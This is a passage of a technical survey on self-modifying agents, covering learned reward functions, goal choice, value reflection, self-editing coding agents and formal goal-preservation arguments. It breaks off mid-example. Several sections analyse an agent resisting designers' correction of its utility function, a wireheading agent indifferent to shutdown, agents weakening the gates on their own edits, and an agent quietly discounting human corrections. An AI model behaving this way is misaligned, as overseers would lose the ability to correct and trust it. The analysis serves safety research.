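The learning agents described so far can correct their value estimates, and Dewey's agent can also correct its beliefs about which utility function to serve. In both cases the designer decides in advance what counts as reward or evidence. Other designs let more change, including the reward function, the choice of goals, the utilities of the options, or a written statement of what the agent should care about. Each still needs some standard for telling good changes from bad ones, and that standard stays fixed.

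### Searching for a better reward function

Designers usually reward an agent for the result they want. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the reward and the wanted result as two different things. Their designer scores an agent's whole history *h* with a fitness function *F*, then searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one that produces the fittest agent:

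*r*\* = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*) | the agent learns from *r*].

The average runs over the environments the agent may meet. Researchers now call this the optimal reward problem.

For an agent with unlimited time and computing power, *F* itself would do as well as any other reward. A limited agent may do better with something else. Suppose the delivery robot's owner cares only about how many parts it delivers in its first month in an unfamiliar building. She simulates that month with three reward functions and gets these results:

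| Reward function | Parts delivered |
|---|---|
| 100 per delivery | 40 |
| 100 per delivery, 5 for each new door opened | 55 |
| 100 per delivery, 90 for each new door opened | 30 |

The owner has no interest in doors, but she installs the small bonus because it makes the robot find the short routes early. The large bonus makes it travel around the building instead.

Singh, Lewis and Barto found the same effect in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness measured only how long the agent was not hungry. But the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and at each step it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again. The best reward functions depended on thirst, even though fitness didn't measure it. An agent with such a reward function is rewarded as soon as it drinks, so it learns to drink without first having to discover that drinking makes eating possible.

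A program can also adjust the reward while the agent is learning. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, gave the agent an extra "intrinsic" reward with adjustable settings η, alongside the settings θ of its policy. Two updates alternate:

- θ′ = θ + α × (the gradient, with respect to θ, of task reward plus intrinsic reward)
- η′ = η + β × (the gradient, with respect to η, of the task reward that θ′ earns)

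The agent learns from both the task reward and the intrinsic reward, but only the task reward determines how the intrinsic reward changes. Suppose η is the robot's bonus for trying new doors. Raising η by 1 makes the next policy update increase the robot's chance of trying a new door by 0.02, and each 0.01 increase adds half a delivery a month. Raising η by 1 therefore adds one delivery a month, so the program raises it. Once the robot knows the building, trying new doors reduces deliveries, so the gradient becomes negative and the program lowers η.

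Zheng, Oh and Singh tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots, and it improved results in most of them. In 2020, Zheng and others learned a single reward function from the whole lifetimes of many agents. New agents with a different learning algorithm could also learn from it, so the reward function contained information about what to aim for that didn't depend on how one particular agent learned.

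In all of this work, the agent's reward function changes, while a fixed fitness function or task reward is used to evaluate the result. An outside search or an update rule sets the new reward function, so this is not self-modification in the sense of an action the agent chooses.

### Choosing goals

An agent can also keep its standard of value and use it to choose new goals. Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, argues that an agent needs values both to select goals and to compare plans. It can select a goal knowing only that some state of the world is worth having, but it needs numerical values to compare plans by expected value.

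No agent can evaluate every possible plan, so it uses its goals to choose which ones to consider. Pollock's working assumption is that a plan for achieving a valuable goal will normally have some value, but there are exceptions. In his example, a friend offers someone vanilla ice cream on the condition that they eat a dill pickle first. The plan achieves the goal of getting ice cream, but the ice cream is worth much less after a pickle.

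Storing values as numbers also saves memory. If 150 simple features of the world matter to an agent, Pollock estimates that a ranking of every combination would need at least 2³⁰⁰ entries. An agent that stores a number for each feature and adds them up needs only about 300 entries, plus entries for combinations whose value isn't the sum of their parts, such as ice cream after a pickle. Pollock calls this store the evaluative database.

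A designer could fill in a simple robot's database by hand, but an agent that should value democracy, for example, would have to know a great deal about the world before it could have the concept. Its database therefore has to grow as it learns, and something has to determine the new entries.

Pollock looks at how people correct theirs. A woman longs to travel abroad, saves up and goes. She finds the flights tedious and the food unpleasant, and it would be irrational of her to keep the desire. She might also go on saying that she likes foreign travel for years before she notices that she never enjoys it. Both her desire and her general liking can be mistaken, and what shows the mistake is how much she likes her situation while she is travelling. Pollock calls this feeling "situation-liking" and treats it as the last court of appeal. The entry for a feature *S* should be

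EV(*S*) = the expected total change in situation-liking, added up over time, that *S* causes.

The delivery robot could have a crude equivalent, a gauge that combines battery level, motor temperature, collisions and successful deliveries. Suppose its database gives trips across the yard a value of 6, but the last three trips changed the gauge's reading by −3, +1 and −1. The robot lowers the value to the average of those changes, −1, and stops favoring plans that cross the yard.

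Pollock concludes that an agent should judge its situation by how much it would like it if it knew the relevant facts, rather than by how much it likes it now. Someone in a machine that simulates success in physics, for example, would like the situation only because of a false belief. By this rule, the robot should get no credit for raising the gauge by carrying a loose barcode label, provided it finds out that the part never arrived.

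In this design, the database entries are fallible estimates of value, which the agent corrects against its situation-liking. However, situation-liking changes too. Pollock thinks that the agent's built-in responses can cover little more than simple concepts and physical states such as hunger and pain. Other beliefs come to please or displease the agent through conditioning, which he admits is a crude mechanism. Only the built-in responses and the rule for conditioning stay the same. An agent that came to value democracy this way would do so through a long chain of associations, and different experiences could have led it to different values.

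Goal reasoning is a more modest version of goal choice used in planning programs. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) describes a planner that compares what it observes with its plan's predictions. When the two differ, it looks for an explanation, forms a new goal in response and decides which of its goals to pursue. A robot built this way might find the corridor flooded, infer that a pipe has burst, and report the leak before it delivers the part. The robot changes its goals during the trip, but not the designer's rules for forming and ranking them.

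*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with no assigned task in a simulated home. A language model proposes a list of goals for the agent, such as a tidy surface or a full cup, then criticises and revises the list. A classical planner works out the actions for each goal. If the planner finds that no plan exists, the language model has to correct the goal.

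The agent assigns weights to seven values, including enjoyment, achievement and the security of the home, adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. An action's score is the sum of its effects on the seven values, each multiplied by that value's weight. Suppose steadying a wobbling vase adds 5 units of security, and clearing up waste adds 6 units of stewardship, the value of looking after the home. With weights of 0.7 for security and 0.3 for stewardship, steadying the vase scores 3.5 and clearing up the waste scores 1.8. If the weights are swapped, the vase scores 1.5 and the waste 4.2.

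Those weights never change during a run. The agent, which Zhang and colleagues describe as self-directed, decides what to do without instructions, but the designer has already decided how much each result is worth. Zhang and colleagues also had to keep it from cleaning the same table forever, so they gave it less credit for repeating similar actions.

### Goals chosen for surprise

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a way for an agent to keep finding new goals without a designer's list of weights. A goal in this proposal is a state the agent tries to reach, with a reward of 1 for being there and 0 elsewhere, so choosing a goal means choosing a reward function. The agent makes that choice using a "subjective function", a higher-level objective that depends on the agent's own internal state.

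Gershman proposes that an agent choose the goal with the largest expected prediction error, which is the discounted sum of the temporal-difference errors the agent can expect while it pursues that goal. An agent that instead chose the goal with the most expected reward would keep picking the nearest easy one.

The sum has a simple form. Each error adds the discounted estimate for the next state and subtracts the estimate for the present one, so the estimates cancel in pairs and leave only the first. The result for a starting state *s* is

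*U*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − *V̂*(*s*),

where *V* is the value the agent will actually obtain in pursuit of the goal and *V̂* is its estimate, which has to stay fixed or change slowly during the calculation. The agent is drawn to goals that will go better than it has learned to expect.

Suppose the delivery robot has a free afternoon and three possible destinations, and each trip ends on arrival.

| Goal | Value obtained | Current estimate | Expected surprise |
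|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Shelf behind a heavy door | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Roof, which it can't reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the robot practises reaching the shelf and improves, the estimate rises to 0.6 and the surprise falls to 0, so it looks for another goal. It never chooses goals that are too easy or impossible.

After that the robot has no preference among the three. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture, α*V* + (1 − α)*U*, which can make the robot act on curiosity while it has much to learn and on ordinary value afterwards. With α at 0.25, the charger scores 0.225 and the shelf 0.45 at first. Once the robot has mastered the shelf, the shelf's score drops to 0.15, and the robot goes back to the charger.

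In this design, the goals and their reward functions change, but α and the formula used to evaluate the goals stay fixed. One worry is that an agent that can choose its own rewards might declare every state rewarding. Gershman answers that such an agent would soon predict reward everywhere, so its expected surprise would fall to 0. If it slowed its own learning to keep being surprised, it would obtain less value.

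The answer holds only after the agent's estimates have adjusted. Before then, an agent that made everything rewarding would get a burst of positive surprise, and one that could keep increasing its rewards might get another burst with each increase. Gershman's basic version prevents these repeated bursts by limiting rewards to 0 or 1, but he also mentions extending it to richer reward functions.

Under Gershman's formula, an agent whose estimates are too high will avoid finding out the truth, because finding out brings negative surprise. Gershman counts this in the theory's favour as psychology, since people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. For someone designing a machine, it is a reason for caution, because a rule that discourages an agent from inventing pleasures can still lead it to avoid correcting estimates that are too high.

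### Refining values by reflection

The agents above change their values in response to what happens to them. An agent might also change its values by thinking. Suppose it values option A at 10 and option B at 9. It hasn't thought much about B, and expects that more thought will show B to be worth 13 or 5, with equal probability.

Suppose an agent values option A at 10 and option B at 9, and thinking longer would show that B is worth either 13 or 5, with equal probability. If the agent acts now, it picks A and gets 10. If it thinks first, it will pick B if B is worth 13 and A if B is worth 5. The expected value of its choice is then 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.5, so thinking is worth up to 1.5. The agent gains because it can choose after learning what B is worth, even though it doesn't expect its estimate of B to rise, since the average of 13 and 5 is still 9.

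Thinking would be worth nothing if it could only change the agent's estimate of B to 9.5 or 8.5, because the agent would choose A either way. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a stronger result for a different kind of reflection, in which the agent examines its best option more closely and discovers two ways to carry it out.

In one example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and quarrel over it. "Divide the orange" at first seems like a single option. Then they ask what each wants it for and learn that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the zest, so giving each of them that part suits both far better than other ways of dividing it.

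For a single agent, the theorem rests on two conditions. The first is the refinement reflection principle. If option A splits into two finer options worth *u*₁ and *u*₂, and *q* is the probability that the agent would have done A in the first way, then

*U*₀(A) = E[*q u*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂].

First, the agent's present value for A must equal the value it expects A to have, on average, after reflection. Second, the agent must assign some probability to *u*₁ and *u*₂ being different.

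An agent's expected value rises when it can distinguish two ways of doing A that differ in value, because it can then choose the better one. Before, it valued A at a weighted average of the two, and the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than any weighted average of them if both weights are above 0. For example, if A is worth 10 and turns out to have two ways of being done, worth 12 and 8 and equally likely beforehand, the agent can now choose the first and get 12.

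In decision-tree terms, the agent had drawn a chance node where there should have been a choice node, so it averaged over two branches when it could have taken the better one. The theorem applies only if the finer options are things the agent can do. If the delivery robot discovers that "take the corridor" covers both a dry floor and a wet one, it has learned something about the option, but it can't choose whether the floor is wet.

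The reflection principle also limits which changes count as refinement. Suppose an agent values B at 9 and knows that a procedure would make it value B at 13. This breaks the principle, so the theorem gives the agent no reason to undergo the procedure. Either the agent should already value B at 13, or it should not regard the procedure as giving a clearer view of its values. However, the principle concerns only what the agent expects, so an agent that wrongly trusts a biased process can satisfy it and still end up with worse values.

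Reflection takes time, so London and Mohseni add a stopping rule for cases where each round of thought gains less than the one before. The agent should continue as long as it expects the next round to gain at least as much value as it uses up. If successive rounds would gain 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and each uses up 0.5, the agent stops after two rounds with a net gain of 1.1. The rule assumes that the agent can estimate those gains with little effort, which critics of constant deliberation would doubt.

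An agent can sometimes resolve a conflict between its values without settling how much each one matters. Suppose a robot carrying a part can go through a corridor, which scores 8 for speed and 3 for care, or a loading bay, which scores 4 for speed and 7 for care. To choose, it needs to know how much speed a unit of care is worth. Then it notices that it could strap the part down before taking the corridor, and that this option would score 8 for both. The new option beats the loading bay however the robot weighs speed against care. London and Mohseni prove only that such an option may turn up, as long as the agent's beliefs allow for it.

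London and Mohseni conclude more broadly that rational agents should treat their utility functions as provisional and "refine, then maximize". But their model contains a fixed standard, the complete utility function of an ideal agent that has considered every possible distinction. The ordinary agent starts with the coarse part of that function and fills in more of it. They say they are modelling a more exact statement of commitments the agent already has, not a change of preferences. So the agent only gains knowledge of its values, and the theorem doesn't cover an agent that might come to want something contrary to its present values.

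### Rewriting code under a fixed score

Agents built on language models can change much more of themselves, because their instructions and tools are text and code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own program. It repeatedly picks a version from an archive of earlier ones, has it propose a change to its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. In experiments, its success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to repair, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

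The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The Darwin version uses testing instead of proof. It modifies its policy by changing its editing tools and working methods, but the test score used to evaluate each version stays fixed.

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, point out that a score leaves many decisions open, such as whether an agent should replace an algorithm or tune the one it has, and when it should abandon an idea. They tested whether a short written statement of values would affect those decisions.

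The agent ran on the language model Claude Opus 5 and improved a program for solving a given task. In each session of up to 30 minutes, it read a file of instructions and the log of earlier sessions, made the one change that would most advance its stated values, tested it, and saved the result. It remembered nothing between sessions except what it had saved. Separate safety rules required it to check its work and not to change the scoring. At the start of every session, the system restored the original values and rules.

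Four statements of about 135 words each followed the main groups in Schwartz's theory. The two controls were a placebo of similar length, unrelated to the work, and a single sentence saying that the agent had no inherent values. Liang and colleagues ran each of the six versions ten times on each of six tasks, with 15 sessions per run, for a total of 360 runs and 5,400 sessions.

The six tasks were a contest problem from the ALE-Bench collection, packing circles into a square, matching product records, finding formulas that fit data, the sliding-tile game 2048, and a hard variant of Tetris. After each run, a separate program scored the results on cases the agent had not seen. The table combines the results from all six. The effect size δ is the chance that a run with the statement beats a run with no values, minus the chance of the reverse.

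| Statement | What it asks for | δ | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Bold changes, with several approaches kept alive | +0.38 | < 0.001 |
| Conservation | Small, well-checked steps that reuse what works | −0.27 | 0.003 |
| Self-enhancement | Beating the standing record | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Self-transcendence | Code that people can follow, and a fair share of resources | −0.16 | 0.043 |
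| Placebo | Afternoon light, rain and birdsong | −0.06 | 0.355 |

The effects varied between tasks. On the contest problem, every run with the openness statement beat every run with the conservation statement, but on 2048 the two statements did equally well. Of the thirty comparisons with the no-values control on single tasks, six had a *p* value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce one or two. One of the six was for the placebo, an irrelevant text that lowered scores on 2048. Since irrelevant text can also affect scores, a single result of this kind is weak evidence.

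The clearest evidence comes from the programs the agents wrote. In the contest problem, the program gets a map of mackerel and sardines and must draw a polygon that encloses as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. All ten openness runs ended with methods that could build up a region of any shape, while all ten conservation runs kept to a simpler method that adjusts columns. In circle packing, the openness programs averaged 1,541 lines of code and the conservation programs 832. Language models that reviewed the programs gave the openness programs lower average ratings for ease of maintenance.

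The statements had more effect when the agent had more freedom. In a second version of 2048, the agent could tune a ready-made game engine but not replace it, and the spread between the average scores fell from 1.81 standard deviations to 0.70.

### What happened when agents edited the text

Liang and colleagues kept the agent's values fixed in their main experiment. In a follow-up on the contest problem, they let the agent edit its statement of values in every session and keep the new wording for the next one. They again ran each version ten times for 15 sessions, with the same safety rules, model and scoring.

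| Starting statement | Score with fixed values | Score with editable values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the best and worst averages shrank from 60,383 to 20,391. Of the six changes, only the fall in openness and the rise in conservation were statistically significant. Openness still came first and conservation last, but openness no longer beat the no-values control by a significant margin.

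Some of this narrowing could be luck, because extreme results tend to be less extreme on a second try. Luck probably doesn't explain most of it, though, because the results for the fixed statements were so clearly separated. Editing helped the agents that started with a poor statement for this task and hurt the ones that started with a good one. The average over all six versions hardly changed, going from about 548,300 to 546,300.

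From a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues report that most of the edited statements became highly specific to the task and tended to grow to several times their original length. Statements about boldness or caution in general became mostly advice on one problem. That may be why the scores converged. If agents with different starting values add notes about the same polygons and the same scoring program, those notes will be similar and will make up a growing share of each statement.

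Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the design of values. They also tried two statements that a research agent had distilled from papers on AI, and neither did detectably better than having no values. The evidence supports the claim that agents free to edit a good statement made it less useful for raising the score, but it doesn't show that people write better values than machines. A language model helped draft all four of the main statements, and the agents improved on the worst statement in the experiment, conservation, which the researchers had edited themselves.

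A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a value statement is flawed. The agent given the self-transcendence text was told to take no more than its share of a common machine and to serve people rather than earn credit, so it might reasonably give up some points to follow those instructions. Liang and colleagues say that high benchmark scores do not make a set of values ethically better or an agent safe.

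These statements are instructions, not utility functions, because they assign no numbers to outcomes and the agent doesn't compute an expected value from them. They belong to the agent's value structure because they set priorities where the task leaves a choice, but their effect depends on how the model interprets them. When Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement as a set of rules with the same priorities, the score on the contest problem fell from 571,927 to 559,659. The rules were also longer, which may account for part of the drop. With Claude Haiku, a cheaper model, the openness and conservation statements produced similar scores. By contrast, two correct descriptions of one utility function would rank outcomes identically, regardless of their length or the program that used them.

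It is also harder to say what standard the edits were judged by. In the search for a better reward, the fitness function is the standard. Here the agent chose its own edits after reading its current statement and the record of what had worked. Within the limits set by the score and the safety rules, its choices presumably depended on dispositions the model acquired in training. Liang and colleagues did not test the edited statements on other tasks. Doing so would help to show whether the agents had found better general priorities or had only written longer notes about the original task.

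## Whether an expected-value maximiser would change its own utility function

The coding agents that could edit their own statements of values did so, often heavily, without ever calculating whether a new statement was worth having. An agent that maximises expected value would do that calculation before changing its utility function. According to the best-known argument, it would nearly always decide against the change. Later work has made the argument exact and identified several kinds of agent for which it fails.

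### The goal-preservation argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, which he calls drives, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. One of these is a drive to protect the utility function from modification. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value.
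2. It calculates expected value with the utility function it has now.
3. It can predict how a new utility function would change what it does later.
4. What it would do under the new function is worth less, by the present function, than what it would do otherwise.

If all four are true, the agent turns the change down.

Suppose the delivery robot makes ten trips a day, each worth 8.8, for a total of 88. It could install the function that assigns 100 to a full battery at the end of the day and values nothing else, and it would then sit on the charger. Its present function assigns 0 to a day on the charger, so the robot compares 88 with 0 and refuses the change. The 100 doesn't affect the decision, because the robot doesn't yet have the function that assigns it.

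Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the change. Faster route-finding software would raise the robot's score by its present utility function, and Omohundro expects AI systems to want improvements of that kind. He expects "almost all" systems to protect their utility functions, but discusses some that would want to modify them.

### Two early formal versions

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from the 2000s, can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function. Before each rewrite, it must prove that the new program has a strictly higher expected utility. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine could rewrite its utility function only after proving the rewrite "useful according to the present utility function" (quoted in Hibbard, 2012, *Model-based Utility Functions*).

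The rule allows the machine to change its goals. But to adopt the battery function, a delivery robot built this way would have to prove that idle days are worth more than 88 according to its delivery function. That is false, so a sound proof system could not prove it. The rule also makes the machine pass up any improvement it can't prove.

Hibbard proves a similar result for an agent that compares expected values directly. Each policy π takes the history *h* and returns an action *a*′ together with the policy π′ to use next. The value of a policy is

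*v*(π, *h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ*v*(π′, *ha*′),

and the value after an action is the average over the observations that might follow. The same utility function *u* scores every step, whichever policy is in charge by then. The agent's own policy, π\*, always picks the pair of action and next policy with the highest value. According to Hibbard's Proposition 4, the next policy it picks is always π\* itself.

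The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy would have a strictly higher value than staying with π\*. Then the other policy must do better than π\* after at least one observation. But π\* would pick the best available pair at that point too, so no other policy can do better.

The proposition assumes a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program. It also assumes that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement, which Hibbard finds reasonable because modification takes effort. Everitt and colleagues object that this last assumption makes the result weak. The proposition shows that one of the best policies does not modify itself, but other policies with equally high scores might.

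Hibbard argues that the proposition does not prevent an agent from improving its world model. The agent corrects its predictions by checking them against what has already happened, but it judges a new utility function by using its current one to evaluate the future outcomes it expects.

### Three ways to score a change

In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, every action has two parts:

*a*ₜ = (*ǎ*ₜ, *u*ₜ₊₁).

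The first part, *ǎ*ₜ, is what the agent does in the world, such as moving a knight. The second is the utility function it will have at the next step. An agent keeps its current utility function by selecting *u*ₜ again.

The agent can install any utility function at any step without penalty. This assumption deliberately exaggerates what a real machine could do. If an agent that can rewrite itself without limit does no harm by doing so, an agent with less power to rewrite itself has fewer opportunities to do harm.

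In another version, the action selects the next policy instead. The two versions are nearly equivalent, because a utility function determines which policies are best for it, and every policy is best for some utility function. One such function gives 1 if the last action was the one the policy would have chosen, and 0 otherwise.

Everitt and colleagues then define three kinds of agent by how they calculate the value of an action. In each formula, *h*′ is the history after the next percept, and *V*(*h*′, π) is the value of continuing from there under policy π.

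- Hedonistic: *Q*(*ha*) = E[*u*ₜ₊₁(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π)]
- Ignorant: *Q*(*ha*) = E[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ*V*ₜ(*h*′, π)]
- Realistic: *Q*(*ha*) = E[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ*V*ₜ(*h*′, πₜ₊₁)]

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent scores the whole future with its present utility function (marked by the subscript in *V*ₜ), but assumes that its present policy π will keep choosing its actions, whatever policy it installs. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but assumes that the policy it installs, πₜ₊₁, will choose its actions.

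The chess agent, which can send a command that sets its utility to a constant 1, shows the difference. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, honest play earns 0.5 a step, and the agent plays carelessly after the change, because every move now scores 1. By the original function, careless play earns only 0.1 a step. A steady income of *x* a step adds up to *x* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*x*. Counting from the first move after the command, the agents calculate as follows:

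| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of changing it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps it |

All three start with the same utility function, the same beliefs about chess and the same options. The ignorant agent might send the command because it breaks ties at random. It would expect to keep earning 5 by the original function but would actually earn 1. It resembles the naive planner, who fails to foresee a change of values, and the realistic agent resembles the sophisticated planner. The difference is that here the agent's own action causes the change.

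### Why the three agents behave differently

Theorem 14 covers hedonistic agents. Every utility function in the model assigns each step a value between 0 and 1, so the total value of any future is at most 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 in the example. A policy that always installs the utility function that is always 1 reaches this maximum whatever moves it makes, and is therefore optimal.

The theorem holds even if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts its own later behaviour. It can know that it will play chess badly and not count that as a loss. Everitt and colleagues worry most about a hedonistic agent that, after changing its utility function, cares only about surviving to enjoy its constant utility of 1, since people might find that agent hard to stop. They add that in milder cases the agent might not care whether anyone shuts it down.

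Theorem 15 concerns two policies for an ignorant agent that are identical except that they install different successors at one step. The agent calculates each policy's value from its own moves in the world, the percepts it expects and its present policy. These are the same in both cases, so the two values are equal and the agent has no reason to avoid a harmful modification, such as running into a rock that damages its computer. Designers typically produce ignorant agents when they treat the agent and the world as separate and assume that nothing the agent does can affect the agent itself.

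The reassuring result is Theorem 16, which shows that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will choose actions just as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the agent's policy at step *t* is still optimal under the original utility function, and the agent considers a successor that would act worse than the original policy after at least one percept. Because the agent assigns every percept a probability above 0, the successor has a strictly lower expected value than the original policy, so the agent rejects it. Any policy the agent does install is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies at step *t* + 1.

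This improves on Hibbard's proposition because it needs no rule for breaking ties. The agent may rewrite itself often, but only in ways that are harmless by its original utility function. The designer doesn't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function. Such a penalty might block useful changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way.

The guarantee covers only situations that arise, so a successor might behave badly in a situation the agent will never reach. Everitt and colleagues also call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well according to the original utility function, since that is what their value function measures. The more useful result is that Omohundro's argument requires two separate abilities of an agent, foreseeing how a modification would change its behaviour and judging that behaviour by its current utility function.

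A realistic agent protects its utility function even when the function is wrong, so it would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. It might also rewrite itself to stop exploring. If it takes a random action one time in ten, for example, each random action loses some expected utility according to its present beliefs. But if those beliefs are mistaken, the random actions might reveal the mistake.

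Learning what to value can fail in a similar way. If a designer implements it by repeatedly replacing the utility function, a realistic agent will want to prevent the next replacement. Dewey's agent avoids this problem because it learns without changing its utility function.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The realistic agent in Theorem 16 always finds the best action, unlike real agents. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to the theorem when the agent is slightly imperfect. It considers four imperfections: the agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too heavily.

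The table gives the most utility an agent can lose from step *t* onwards because of each shortcoming. The examples use a discount factor of 0.9, which limits the loss to at most 10.

| Shortcoming | Largest loss | Example with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε below the best | ε / γᵗ⁻¹, up to a limit of 1 / (1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45, 10 at step 67 |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε a step | 2ε / (1 − γ) | 0.2 at any step |
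| Predicted probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at any step |
| Discount factor too low | Depends on the two discount factors | The same at any step |

The ε in each row measures a different kind of error, so the losses are not directly comparable. But only imperfect choice does more harm as time passes. In the example, the possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps until it reaches a total loss.

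Discounting causes the growth. Suppose the agent could earn 1 a step, and installs a successor that works perfectly for 66 steps and then earns nothing. Measured at step 67, the loss is 10. Discounted to step 1, it is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is within the agent's error tolerance of 0.01. An agent that kept a single policy, accurate to within 0.01 in every situation, could not lose more than 0.01 measured at any step. The successor doesn't have to meet that standard, because the first agent evaluated it only at step 1.

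Heavier discounting speeds up the deterioration. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same tolerance, the agent would lose everything by about step 918.

Agents with the other three shortcomings still choose perfectly by their own slightly mistaken standards, so they preserve those standards for the same reason that a perfect agent preserves its own. An agent that combines several shortcomings can get worse over time only if imperfect choice is one of them. If the agent makes no errors in its choices, the result for imperfect choice reduces to Theorem 16.

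These figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, that nobody corrects it, and that it has no explicit knowledge of its own errors. They doubt that such knowledge would help if the agent's reasoning about it contained the same errors. By its own discounted standard, the agent never loses more than 0.01. The loss matters to people who care about step 67 as much as step 1 and had the agent discount the future only to keep its calculations manageable.

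### Edits that raise utility now and spoil learning later

An agent can also keep its utility function but become worse at maximising it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that rewrite how they learn. Such an agent makes an edit if it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility, as judged on its limited evidence. The paper describes a "utility-learning tension" between this test and the conditions that make learning possible.

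Suppose the delivery robot wants to predict from the time of day whether the corridor door will be open. It fits a polynomial to its past observations and predicts "open" whenever the polynomial is above zero. One available edit raises the polynomial's degree by one, which lets the curve bend once more. This never worsens the best fit to old observations and often improves it. With ten observations at different times, a polynomial of degree nine can match any pattern of open and locked doors, including an accidental one. A perfect fit to those observations is therefore no evidence that the robot can predict whether the door will be open tomorrow.

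Learning theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For the robot's polynomials, it is the degree plus one. A standard guarantee in learning theory is that, given enough examples, a learner will very probably find a rule almost as good as the best one in its family, wherever the data come from. Wang and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that this guarantee still holds when an agent modifies itself if and only if all the rules the agent could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. A robot that can keep raising the degree of its polynomials does not meet this condition, even though the polynomials of any single degree have a finite VC dimension.

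Their remedy is to accept an edit only if it meets two conditions. First, the edit must reduce the error on separate validation data by more than chance could explain. If the measured error is accurate to within 0.03 and the designer wants a real gain of 0.02, the required reduction is 2 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08. An edit that lowers the error from 0.30 to 0.22 meets this condition, but one that lowers it only to 0.25 does not. Second, the new family of rules must lie inside a larger family of limited flexibility that the designer fixed in advance.

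With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least 0.02. If the agent starts with a true error of 0.30 and the best attainable is 0.10, it can make at most ten edits. However, an agent that can edit the gates may have an incentive to weaken them. Wang and colleagues say the gates themselves must be protected, and they don't claim to have solved that problem.

An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well, since the guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data and the agent meets only one. Wang and colleagues prove that edits will increase flexibility without limit, but their proof covers only a utility function that includes an explicit bonus for flexibility. For other utility functions, they show that nothing rules this out unless there is a cap.

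The result is consistent with Theorem 16. A realistic agent that could foresee the damage to its learning would count it as a loss and refuse the edit. The robot with the polynomial judges each edit only by present evidence, so it lacks the foresight that the goal-preservation argument requires.

The same researchers, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), extend the idea in a position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They describe an agent that learns from both task reward and human corrections. Through a series of edits, it gives corrections less and less weight, so each one changes it less than before. It still does its task well, so ordinary tests of its behaviour don't detect the change.

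They illustrate this with a small artificial classification task. One learner stopped training at a fixed budget, and the other trained for more than twice as long. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.915. When both received the same corrections, the first learner improved by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044. The evidence is weak, because the 0.0006 difference is much smaller than the reported margins of ±0.0039 and ±0.0033. The researchers also decided how long each learner trained, so neither modified itself.

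### Changing a goal in order to serve it

Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues similarly assume that the agent's next observation doesn't depend on which utility function it has installed. Neither assumption holds if other agents can inspect the agent's code and respond to what they find. The agent may then have good reason to change its goals.

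Suppose a rival firm's robot shares the loading bay and can threaten to block the door unless the delivery robot gives up its place in the queue. A trip without a threat is worth 8 to the delivery robot. Giving in to a threat is worth 5. Refusing is worth 2, because the rival then blocks the door. Blocking the door also delays the rival, so it makes the threat only if it expects the delivery robot to give in.

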